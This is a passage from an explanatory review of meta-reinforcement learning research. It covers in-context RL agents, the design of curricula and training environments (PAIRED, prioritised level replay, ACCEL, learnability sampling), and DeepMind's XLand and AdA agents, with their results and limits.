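where D measures how different the training and test distributions are and γ is the discount factor. D is at most the difference in starting states plus a multiple of the largest differences in dynamics and rewards, and the multiple grows with the length of the episode.

The number of training tasks does not appear in this term. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the return can't exceed 10. If D is 0.02, the term equals 2, so the theorem can't rule out a fall of 2 points even after training on a million tasks from the same distribution. An actual agent may lose much less. Liu also considers agents that train on a broad range of tasks but are tested on only some of them. In that case, adding training tasks that have little to do with the test tasks has limited benefit and can even weaken the guarantee.

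### Learning from recordings of other learners

The original memory-based agents trained in live environments. In-context reinforcement learning often trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recordings of play instead. The trained agent then adapts by using the record of play in its input, without changing its weights.

Algorithm Distillation (2022) trains a transformer on recordings of other agents as they learn. In each recording, play goes from clumsy to skilled, and the transformer learns to predict the next action from everything before it. To predict well, it has to continue the improvement, so in a new task it can improve on its own earlier attempts. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT, 2023) receives a sample of experience from a task, along with a new situation in that task, and learns to predict what an expert would do there. When the sample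 is small, it could have come from several tasks, and the predictions should spread over the actions that suit each task. In effect, the agent guesses which task it is in, choosing likelier tasks more often, as PEARL does.

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) extended DPT to 209 training tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, simulated driving and building heating. The recordings contain about 710 million steps, and the model has 928 million parameters. The researchers tested the model on 46 tasks from the same domains that they had kept out of training, starting it with either nothing or up to 2,500 steps of expert play on the new task. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the expert gets 100%.

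When the model could consult expert play, it scored 102% on unseen driving tasks, 100% on a set of industrial control problems, and 92% and 78% in two domains about energy use in buildings. Starting with nothing to consult, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains. These scores may be high partly because the new tasks needed little adaptation. On the training tasks in four domains, including driving, the model was already close to expert level in its first episode, before it had much experience to learn from. Performing well on the first attempt is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model learns within a task.

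The two exceptions were robot manipulation domains, where the held-out tasks were less like the training ones. The model did clearly worse there without demonstrations, and Polubarov and colleagues conclude that it is good at using information but limited in its ability to explore to get it. It also can't move to an eleventh domain, because each format of observations and actions needs its own input and output networks.

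### Learning the learning rule

All these agents learn to adapt within a few episodes. Meta-learning can also produce a general algorithm for training new agents over millions of steps. In Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, a separate network replaces the update rule that researchers normally write by hand. The network takes an agent's recent play as input and outputs targets, and the agent adjusts its weights to move its policy and predictions towards them. The outer loop improves the network based on how well the agents it trains perform.

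The researchers developed one version of the DiscoRL rule on 57 Atari games, then used it to train agents on ProcGen, a set of games not used in its development. It outperformed established algorithms there, including PPO, which showed that the rule could transfer to unfamiliar games. Each agent still started with random weights and needed a long period of training. DiscoRL could make that training more effective, but it doesn't give an agent a person's ability to pick up a game in a few minutes.

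### How varied do the training tasks have to be?

Meta-World is a widely used test of adaptation, with 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Its easiest meta-learning test, ML1, uses a single task and changes the position of the goal. Its hardest, ML45, trains an agent on 45 tasks and tests it on the other five. *Vintix II* scored 85% on new goal positions without demonstrations, but ML45 was one of the two tests on which it struggled. Polubarov and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider ML45 unrealistic without additional information. Practice at opening drawers may not teach an agent much about what a different task requires.

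Details of the procedure affect what these scores mean. In ML1, the goal has to stay in the same place from one episode to the next, so that the agent can find it and use what it has learned. Polubarov and colleagues found that some earlier work, including their own, had let the goal move between episodes. Undocumented changes to Meta-World over the years, including to its rewards, had also made published scores hard to compare. A revised benchmark, Meta-World+ (2025), lets researchers reproduce results from the different versions.

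Meta-World's tasks differ in many ways at once, so it doesn't show which kind of variety matters. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, separated two kinds with a game called ColorGrid. The agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid of cells, each with its own reward, and tries to find the best cell and stay there. The researchers can change the rewards or rearrange the cells, which changes where each move leads. The 81 cells can be arranged in about 10¹²⁰ ways. The researchers trained a version of RL² on different numbers of arrangements and reward functions, and gave it six episodes to adapt to each test task.

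Training on more arrangements or more reward functions helped the agent generalise, but only a varied mixture of both closed the gap between training and test performance. An agent that has seen thousands of arrangements but only a few reward functions can work out which of those functions applies, without learning how to search for the best cell. That strategy fails when the rewards are new.

This makes training hard to design, because environments are becoming easy to generate while useful rewards remain hard to write. Most meta-RL research uses small problems for this reason, with a few exceptions such as DeepMind's AdA. Grigsby and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour foundation models, which train without task rewards by learning to pursue a wide range of possible objectives. In a single arrangement of ColorGrid, these models could adapt to new rewards, but they failed when training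 included several arrangements because they could not identify which one they were in. A hybrid called MetaBFM adds a memory that infers the arrangement and learns from task rewards where available. It matched ordinary meta-RL on the kinds of task it was trained on and could also handle reward functions outside the training set.

### Does meta-training give agents human-like priors?

Meta-learning lets an agent acquire priors from experience, but these may differ from the priors that people bring to a new game. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* with a game on a 7 × 7 board of covered tiles. One red tile is visible at the start, and the player has to uncover all the other red tiles while turning over as few blue ones as possible.

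On half of the boards, the red tiles followed simple rules, forming a straight chain, a branching tree or a loop. The researchers wanted to know whether players used these rules or only the looser patterns that result from them, such as red tiles tending to be adjacent. They trained a network to predict each tile from the rest of the board, then used its predictions to generate a second set of boards. These had similar statistics, including the number of red tiles and how often neighbours matched, but no rule had produced them.

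The agents were recurrent networks like those of Wang and colleagues. Each trained for a million episodes on one type of board and then played new boards of the same type. Fifty people, 25 for each type, played the same test boards without any training.

People did better on boards with rules than on boards without them, while the agents did better on boards without rules. On the boards with rules, people found red tiles more reliably in the second half of a game, as they would if they had recognised the shape and were completing it, but the agents' success rate fell slightly. In one example, once people had uncovered enough of a chain, they followed the line without a mistake, while agents still tried tiles to the side.

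People outperformed the first agents on both types of board, so the agents might just have been poor learners. Kumar and colleagues ruled this out by making the network's first layer convolutional, which makes it easier to detect which parts of a board are close together. The new agent outperformed people on the boards without rules but still did worse than them on the boards with rules. The training boards were the same as before, so the change in the network's design had altered which regularities it learned. The assumptions an agent acquires therefore depend on its network as well as its tasks.

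Another experiment by Wang and colleagues, based on a 1949 study of monkeys, had more favourable results. In the original study, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After enough practice with different pairs, they needed only one try with a new pair to know which object to choose. Wang and colleagues gave an agent the same problem with photographs. The best agents also chose correctly from the second try onwards, with photographs they had not seen in training. This required something like an abstract rule that choosing one picture is rewarded and choosing the other isn't. But even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached the highest possible performance.

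The two results are compatible. The agent given the monkeys' task saw new photographs, so it could rely only on the rule, while an agent on Kumar's boards could score fairly well using statistical patterns alone. Training seems to produce a human-like assumption most readily when easier strategies earn little reward. Kumar and colleagues tested only small networks on one kind of puzzle. They suggest that even a simple network might learn to prefer simple rules through meta-learning if its set of environments were rich enough, though this could take an impractical amount of experience.

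## How are varied training environments made and chosen?

Building thousands of training environments by hand is impractical, so researchers write programs that generate them. The program's design limits what can vary between environments. Researchers may then add an automatic curriculum, a procedure that selects training tasks to suit the agent's current ability.

### Ways of making variety

Domain randomisation is common in robotics, where agents often practise in simulation before controlling a real machine. A simulator never matches the real friction, weights and lighting exactly, so researchers draw new values for each episode from ranges they have chosen. A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, as long as the robot's properties fall within that range. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement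 learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, as an example of this kind of transfer.

Procedural generation can also build a new layout from each random seed, as in ProcGen. But random placement seldom produces much structure. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) that blocks scattered at random in a grid are unlikely to form walls, so an agent trained on such grids gets little practice with mazes.

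POET, a method from 2019, gradually evolves more structured terrain for a simulated two-legged walker. It makes small changes to existing levels, keeps the levels on which an agent scores between 50 and 300, and changes those again, according to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). POET trains a population of specialists, each suited to a particular level.

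*Kinetix* (2024) generates random two-dimensional physics puzzles. A puzzle might contain a vehicle, a lever or a pile of loose shapes, and the agent controls every motor and thruster. The goal is always to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one. An agent trained on these puzzles could solve some of 74 handmade levels without any practice on them, and with further training it learned difficult ones faster than an agent starting from scratch.

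Generative models can now make environments too. In OMNI-EPIC (2024), a language model writes the code for a simulated world and its reward. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a world as video from a written description, producing each frame in response to the player's moves.

| Method | What it can vary | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Friction, weights, colours and other settings | The kinds of object and the task stay the same |
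| Procedural generation | Layouts and objects, and in some cases rules and goals, as in DeepMind's XLand | Nothing appears that the generator's rules don't cover |
| POET | The size and roughness of obstacles | The walker always has the same task of moving forward |
| Kinetix | Shapes, joints, motors and starting positions | The goal never changes, and there are only two dimensions |
| OMNI-EPIC | Whatever a language model can program, including the reward | The code may contain mistakes, and the simulator limits the physics |
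| Genie 3 | Appearance and setting | The rules are only a network's predictions, and researchers have to supply the reward |

### Choosing between three mazes

A generator can make far more levels than an agent has time to play, and the agent would learn nothing from many of them. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 otherwise, and the generator has made three mazes. In the first, a wall seals off the exit. The agent already solves the second 95% of the time and the third 40%.

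A minimising adversary picks the maze where the agent's average return is lowest. A regret-based curriculum picks the one with the highest regret, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's return. A third method picks the maze with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that maze.

| Maze | Agent's return | Best achievable return | Regret | Learnability |
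|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Half-learned | 0.40 | 1 | **0.60** | **0.24** |

The adversary chooses the impossible maze, where the agent can't improve. Selecting by either regret or learnability favours the half-learned maze. Pure domain randomisation doesn't use the agent's results, so it would choose each maze equally often.

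A fourth maze has a route to the exit, but the agent solves it only 5% of the time. Its regret is 0.95, the highest of the four, while its learnability is 0.0475, the same as for the mastered maze. Choosing levels by regret therefore selects the solvable ones on which the agent does worst, rather than those it solves about half the time, which have the highest learnability. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) justify the learnability formula by treating p as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The fourth maze has low learnability because the agent has plenty of room for improvement but few successes to learn from.

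### PAIRED: training a second agent to estimate regret

The table assumes that we know the best achievable return, but for a newly generated level we usually don't. Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, which estimates it by training a second agent, called the antagonist, alongside the main one, the protagonist. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A level-building network places the agent's starting point, the exit and then the walls, one at a time.
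2. Both agents play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The learning algorithm updates the protagonist to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and the level builder to raise it.

The builder gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Agents get a higher return for finishing quickly, so the builder's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the builder has to make harder ones.

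After this training, protagonists solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Each method was tested with only 50 attempts per maze, ten by each of five agents, but the mazes were much more structured than random placement was likely to produce.

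PAIRED's weakness is that the level builder also has to learn by trial and error, and gets a score only after placing many objects. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that in a car-racing game the builder often settled on simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

### Prioritised level replay: returning to useful levels

Prioritised level replay (PLR) needs no level builder. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, let an ordinary generator make the levels and chose which ones the agent should play again:

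1. Decide at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one.
2. Play the level, then update the agent.
3. Score the level by how far the agent's predictions of its return were wrong, averaged over the episode.
4. Record the score and when the agent last played the level.

The reasoning behind the score is that the agent's predictions should be least accurate on levels at the limit of its ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On levels it has no chance of solving, the agent correctly predicts failure.

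The chance of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P-score(i) + ρ × P-stale(i).

In the simplest version, P-score is proportional to 1 divided by the level's rank. P-stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level, because old scores become unreliable as the agent changes. With three levels, the P-score probabilities are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. If the agent last played them 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago and ρ is 0.1, the final probabilities are about 50%, 27% and 23%.

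PLR significantly improved scores on new levels in 10 of the 16 ProcGen games. Combining it with UCB-DrAC, which trains on altered images, raised the average score on new levels by over 76% compared with standard training.

### ACCEL: editing levels

PLR can choose only from levels that its generator makes, and as an agent improves, a randomly generated level is less likely to be at the right difficulty. Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore developed ACCEL, which combines replay with small edits similar to POET's. ACCEL starts with simple levels, such as an empty room. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks or moves the exit. The agent then plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL keeps the level if its estimated regret is high. This works best if small edits usually change the regret only slightly, because editing a useful level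 then tends to produce other useful levels.

Agents trained with ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time in mazes of 51 × 51 cells, which were far larger than the training mazes. Agents trained with PLR succeeded 25% of the time, and the other methods failed.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested ACCEL on a walking task. It produced terrain about as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% as much practice, and it trained a single agent on all of it. On a varied set of extremely difficult levels, that agent succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for PLR. But it seldom succeeded on six levels that POET's agents had solved. Each of POET's agents could specialise in a single level, so its success may not carry over to other levels.

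### What does minimising regret guarantee?

PAIRED aims for a minimax-regret policy, which has the lowest possible worst-case regret:

worst-case regret(π) = maximum over levels θ of [best return on θ − return of π on θ].

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the team of builder and antagonist can do better by changing strategy. This policy solves every solvable level if some policy can do so and success is worth clearly more than failure.

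Jiang, Dennis and colleagues extended the guarantee to a modified PLR that chooses levels by regret. When a share p of training uses these chosen levels and the rest uses random ones, worst-case regret at equilibrium is at most

2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − p)

above the minimum. If returns range from 0 to 1 and p is 0.5, this limit is 1, so it guarantees nothing. At p = 0.95 it is 0.1, and at p = 1 it disappears. The researchers therefore stopped the agent from learning on new random levels, which it now played only so that the program could score them. This version, robust PLR, did better on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks despite learning from less data.

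The guarantee depends on exact regret and on training that reaches equilibrium, and real training may provide neither. Even with exact regret, the curriculum can get stuck. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with no clue to which side the exit is on. The agent gains 1 point for turning towards the exit and loses 1 for turning away from it. It can only guess, so it can do no better than average 0. A player who knew where the exit was would get 1, so the agent's regret stays at 1 however long it trains. If ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, a curriculum that always picks the highest regret will keep choosing T-mazes, and the agent will hardly ever practise on the others.

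The researchers also tested this with a game of 64 levers, one of them correct. Some levels showed the answer and others hid it, and points counted ten times as much when it was hidden. Even with exact regret scores, Robust PLR trained the agent almost entirely on levels that hid the answer. The agent then did little better than guessing, even when it could see the answer. The researchers' own method, ReMiDi, trains the agent on the highest-regret levels first, then keeps its behaviour on those levels fixed while training it on others it can tell apart from them. An agent trained this way learned to pull the correct lever whenever the answer was visible.

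Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause the problem, which they acknowledge was not a major one in many earlier benchmarks. Choosing by learnability doesn't automatically avoid it, because an agent that guesses at random in the T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability, 0.25.

### Does learnability work better than regret?

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's predictions. One estimate, MaxMC, is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus the return it currently predicts, averaged over the episode. If the agent can't tell our three mazes apart and predicts 0.5 in all of them, MaxMC scores both the mastered maze and the half-learned maze 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although their true regrets are 0.05 and 0.60.

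Rutherford and colleagues found a similar problem in JaxNav, a simulation of robots that navigate with laser sensors. They compared several scores on 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Another common estimate, positive value loss, correlated weakly with learnability but often gave high scores to levels the agent had already solved. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts returns badly because it sees so little of each level.

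They replaced these estimates with a simple procedure called Sampling for Learnability. By default, the agent plays 5,000 random levels, and the program keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). The agent then trains for 50 updates, with half its levels from this collection and half new, before the program makes a new collection.

In JaxNav with one robot, every method had a similar average success rate, but learnability sampling did better on each agent's hardest levels. It also outperformed PLR and ACCEL with several robots, and did better on the hardest levels in a standard maze benchmark. These results are good evidence against the usual estimates of regret, but not against regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues used only solvable levels, they could calculate regret as 1 − p, and choosing levels by this score worked about as well as learnability. Without that filter, impossible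 levels get the highest score, and choosing by 1 − p worked poorly.

Their method requires tasks with a clear success or failure and a simulator that can run many episodes with little compute. For games with more detailed scores, they suggest using the variance of an agent's returns on a level. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that when every return is 0 or 1, this variance equals p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level.

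*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later adopted learnability to choose its levels, while other work improved the estimates of regret. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) got significantly better results from PLR and ACCEL with MaxMC than with positive value loss, and *TRACED* (2025) added a measure of how badly a model predicts what will happen next. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) combined a new regret estimate with more frequent feedback for the level builder. Their method consistently outperformed existing ones, especially in larger environments.

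### A comparison on four-legged robots

Most of this evidence comes from mazes and other two-dimensional games. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. Eight settings controlled the slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. A robot succeeded if it walked far enough without falling.

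The table gives success rates for half the methods on two of the robots. "Random" terrain has a quarter of the full difficulty, and "new" terrain is made up of structured courses, such as regular staircases, that no method trained on. The terrain curriculum, a standard method in robotics, makes a robot's terrain harder when at least half of its attempts succeed, and easier when the robot covers too little ground.

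| How the method chooses terrain | Go1: random | Go1: new | Barkour: random | Barkour: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| At random, one-tenth difficulty | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust PLR with learnability scores | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
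| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

On random terrain, robots trained only on easy levels did about as well as those trained with the terrain curriculum, so an easy start seems to explain most of the curriculum's advantage there. On new terrain, however, the curriculum was 7 percentage points ahead on Go1 and 14 or 15 points ahead on Barkour. Adjusting the difficulty therefore helped robots transfer what they had learned.

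No method was best in all 20 comparisons, four for each robot. The terrain curriculum was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of them, ACCEL in 11, and full-difficulty random terrain in none. For the Spot robot, all 14 methods scored within 3.8 points of one another on random terrain. The rankings could change with longer training, because the Go1 and Barkour robots were still improving when training ended.

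The comparison also included improvements to PAIRED. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) had reported that having PAIRED's two agents learn from each other, along with other changes, made it comparable to PLR and ACCEL in mazes, car racing and two-legged walking. On the four-legged robots, copying the antagonist's behaviour into the protagonist changed the success rate on random terrain by at most 1.3 percentage points. Copying in both directions gave the best results on Spot, but with it, another robot, Go2, succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Gilewicz and colleagues tested only in simulation, so the results don't show which curriculum would work best on real robots.

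### More tasks or more relevant tasks?

Adding tasks to a training set may also make the set more diverse and more similar to the test. It may give the agent less practice on each task, as in the Super Mario Bros. experiment.

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) uses controls to separate these effects in models that learn arithmetic. One test task is to find the number before a given one, and one control removes the training tasks most closely related to it, such as finding the number after. If a larger set of tasks still helped, the improvement could not be due to a near-copy of the test task. Another control doubles the training time for sets of 16 tasks, so that the model practises each task as much as it would in a set of eight.

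Banyan is a grid game in which an agent makes objects, for example by transforming one object and then combining the result with another. Seth and colleagues varied three kinds of diversity in the game, one at a time: the number of map layouts, the number of ways to assign objects to a recipe, and the number of recipe structures. Each agent then continued training on new examples of whichever feature had varied.

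In all three cases, agents trained on more examples lost less performance at the switch. But only more varied recipe structures also made them better at their original tasks after they had trained on the new ones. The researchers suggest that an agent can follow the same order of steps when the walls or objects change, but that a new recipe structure requires a new order.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested whether one kind of variety in robot training could substitute for another. It trained policies either on 1 to 16 scenes with the same object or on 1 to 8 objects with one scene each, then tested both groups on new scenes and new objects. Varying whatever would be new in the test helped, although adding objects helped more overall. Adding objects may also have added new scenes, which could explain part of that advantage.

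The variety of training tasks can matter more than the amount of practice on each, but the benefit may be small. In *Forge* (2026), a language model trained on ten kinds of optimisation problem scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, while one trained on three kinds scored 53.0, even though the ten-kind model had less than a third as much data per kind. Spreading the data more thinly did not lower the score, but a difference of 0.6 points is weak evidence that it helped.

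Too much diversity can also slow later learning. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten sets of Banyan tasks in succession. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of training on each set rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it reached only 81% on the tenth, although success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% without further training on it. The agents seemed to keep improving at what all the tasks had in common while learning less about what was particular to each new set. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix. Larger networks, a transformer and three continual-learning methods did not remove it. These agents' weights kept changing, so the result may not apply to agents that adapt in memory with their weights fixed.

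## What happened when meta-learning was scaled to billions of tasks?

Most meta-learning experiments use bandits, small grids or a few dozen robot tasks. Between 2021 and 2023, DeepMind trained agents on a far wider range of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, in which each task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each player a goal made up of simple statements about whether one thing is near, on, holding or able to see another. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is "I see my opponent" and the hider's is "my opponent does not see me". A player earns a point for every step in which its goal is true, and an episode lasts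 900 steps, or two minutes. Players see the world from their own position and know only their own goals.

A goal may offer three alternatives, each requiring three statements to be true at once. With about 200 possible statements, more than 10³⁷ two-player games are possible. Even a small world of 9 × 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. The final agents each played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, or 3.4 million different tasks, over 200 billion steps, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021).

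The agents trained in five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the one before. A filter gave each agent only tasks on which it did better than random play but did not yet score highly. When Stooke and colleagues removed this filter in one experiment, performance fell by about 65%.

### What transferred to new games

The 2021 agents were trained to do well on their first attempt at a task. They earned reward for at least one step in every test task that a person could have solved. They could also play handmade versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, none of which they had trained on.

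In another handmade task, the target stood on a raised floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been just a habit of moving objects around when stuck.

The agents failed when a task needed several ramps. They also fell into a chasm and stayed there, probably because the training worlds had no places they couldn't escape from. In one game, the other player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent only had to lead it onto a particular floor, but the agent never did.

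The agents could learn such tasks with more training. After 100 million extra steps on each of several handmade tasks, their average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, and they learned to lead the follower. Agents that started from random weights reached only 9% with the same practice, so the earlier training helped. But 100 million steps is still about five months of play at normal speed.

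### How AdA worked

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), an agent designed to learn a new task within minutes without changing its weights. The researchers trained it using memory-based meta-RL in a new version of XLand with hidden rules.

The new rules, called production rules, turn some objects into others. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. To make a task, a program chooses a goal and adds one to four rules that the player has to trigger in order. It also adds useless objects and dead-end rules, which can use up something the player needs and make the task impossible. The program can hide all or part of a rule, so the player often has to discover the rules by experiment.

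In training, AdA had one to six attempts, called trials, at each task, and each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. After every trial the world returned to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faced, but AdA kept its memory, as RL² agents do.

AdA's memory was a Transformer that could use roughly the last 1,800 steps, enough for six trials of the maximum length. At each step, the network received an image of the world, the goal, any visible rules, its previous action and reward, and the time and number of trials left. The learning algorithm, Muesli, made actions more likely if they seemed better than the agent's usual behaviour. It also trained the network to predict rewards, values and its own actions up to four steps ahead.

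A form of prioritised level replay selected AdA's training tasks, favouring those where the agent's predictions were still inaccurate in the last trial. Errors in earlier trials are normal because the agent is still exploring, but errors after several attempts suggest that it has more to learn.

Large networks trained poorly from scratch, so the researchers first spent a week training a smaller one. During its first 4 billion steps, AdA also learned to match the smaller network's action probabilities, a technique called distillation. AdA then trained without the smaller network. The whole process took five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, and AdA was still improving at the end.

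The training pool held 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. AdA can have practised only a small fraction of them, at most about 44 million. It trained for 100 billion steps, each trial takes at least 75 steps, and the program ran each selected task for 30 trials before choosing again.

### From exploration to refinement

In a handmade task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The landscape blocks much of the view and has drops that the player can't climb back up.

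With only one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations of objects and either made the cube or reached a dead end. With more trials, it returned to the combination that worked and collected the objects more efficiently. Speed matters because the player earns reward for as long as it holds the cube. In a 30-second trial, getting the cube after 8 seconds instead of 20 leaves 22 seconds to earn reward instead of 10. When AdA had eight trials, its score in the last one was close to that of a version with extra training on the handmade tasks.

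Bauer and colleagues also tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On over 80% of these tasks, AdA's final score was higher when it had more trials. The improvement was especially large on the second trial and continued up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as AdA ever had in training. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not make them worse.

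Another version of AdA trained partly on cooperative tasks for two players. On almost 90% of new tasks, it improved with more trials, and pairs of agents worked out how to divide the work. In one task, they had to pass objects to each other over a wall.

### Which parts of the design mattered?

The researchers changed one part of the system at a time and compared the results.

| Part | Versions compared | Result |
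|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, recurrent network with attention to stored memories, Transformer | The plain recurrent network adapted poorly, attention made up most of the difference, and the Transformer did best |
| Choice of tasks | Random, a filter for suitable difficulty, prioritised level replay | Both selection methods did much better than random choice, and replay did best, especially with many trials |
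| Transformer size | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Larger networks did better after the same number of steps, especially with more trials |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories did better, even when a shorter one could already cover every trial |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave better results, especially for the larger of two networks |
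| Landscape | One empty room or 4,000 worlds | In the empty room, performance fell once the Transformer exceeded 42 million parameters, while with varied worlds it rose up to at least 75 million |
| Distillation | With or without a smaller teacher | Without a teacher, the 265-million-parameter Transformer did much worse than one with 23 million, but with a teacher it did better |

The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, which already made more tasks than an agent could practise. The larger pool therefore probably helped because its worlds and games were more varied, not because it had more combinations. In Banyan, by contrast, too much variety slowed later learning.

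The advantage of larger networks depends on whether total computation is held equal. Each training step takes more computation in a larger network, so with the same total, the 265-million-parameter Transformer completed only 5 billion steps, compared with 23 billion for one with 57 million parameters. Performance was best at around 57 million parameters. A longer memory still helped when total computation was equal.

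Most of these comparisons used a single training run per version. Five runs of a smaller AdA gave similar scores, so the large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The landscape comparison is less certain, because the agents in the empty room and those in the varied worlds also had different teachers.

The number of training trials limited how long AdA could keep learning. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the researchers raised the training maximum to 24 trials and extended the memory, agents kept improving over sessions of more than 30 minutes.

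### Did AdA adapt as quickly as people?

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 handmade tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Each person then attempted every task with one, two, three, five or eight trials, which gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials. Both AdA and the people had higher median scores with more trials. On most tasks, AdA improved at least as steeply as people.

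This is good evidence that AdA needed about as many tries as people to improve at these tasks, but weaker evidence about how well each could play. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore also compared the scores after dividing each group's by its own maximum. On that scale, a group that improves from 20 points to 40 looks the same as one that improves from 40 to 80. This comparison shows how quickly each group approached its best score, but not which played better. Some conditions also favoured people, who saw a much sharper picture and had unlimited time to read any visible rules before each trial.

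The tasks also suited AdA. None of the 30 had appeared in its training, but they used the same colours, shapes and types of rule. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to more than 400 years of play at normal speed, while the people had only their practice tasks. The researchers used scores on the handmade tasks to choose AdA's training settings, so these tasks were not a fully independent test.

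People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Training tasks rarely required such a tool, and AdA failed. Watching a person succeed didn't help, although demonstrations did help AdA with some simpler tasks, such as short navigation problems. People failed at one task that AdA could solve, combining eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off. The researchers think the controls were probably too difficult for the human players.

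AdA also did not appear to plan its exploration around the number of trials it had. Its score on the first trial was almost the same whether that was its only trial or the first of eight. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' bandit agent gave up reward on its first pull to find out which arm was best. AdA's behaviour may have been the best policy for XLand, where exploring doesn't necessarily reduce reward. But the researchers note that its training may have discouraged giving up early reward to explore, because it counted the rewards from every trial and gave less weight to later ones.

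It is therefore reasonable to claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale to tasks like those it trained on. That claim doesn't extend to unfamiliar tasks in general, and AdA could fail even with familiar objects and controls, as it did in Spacer Tool.

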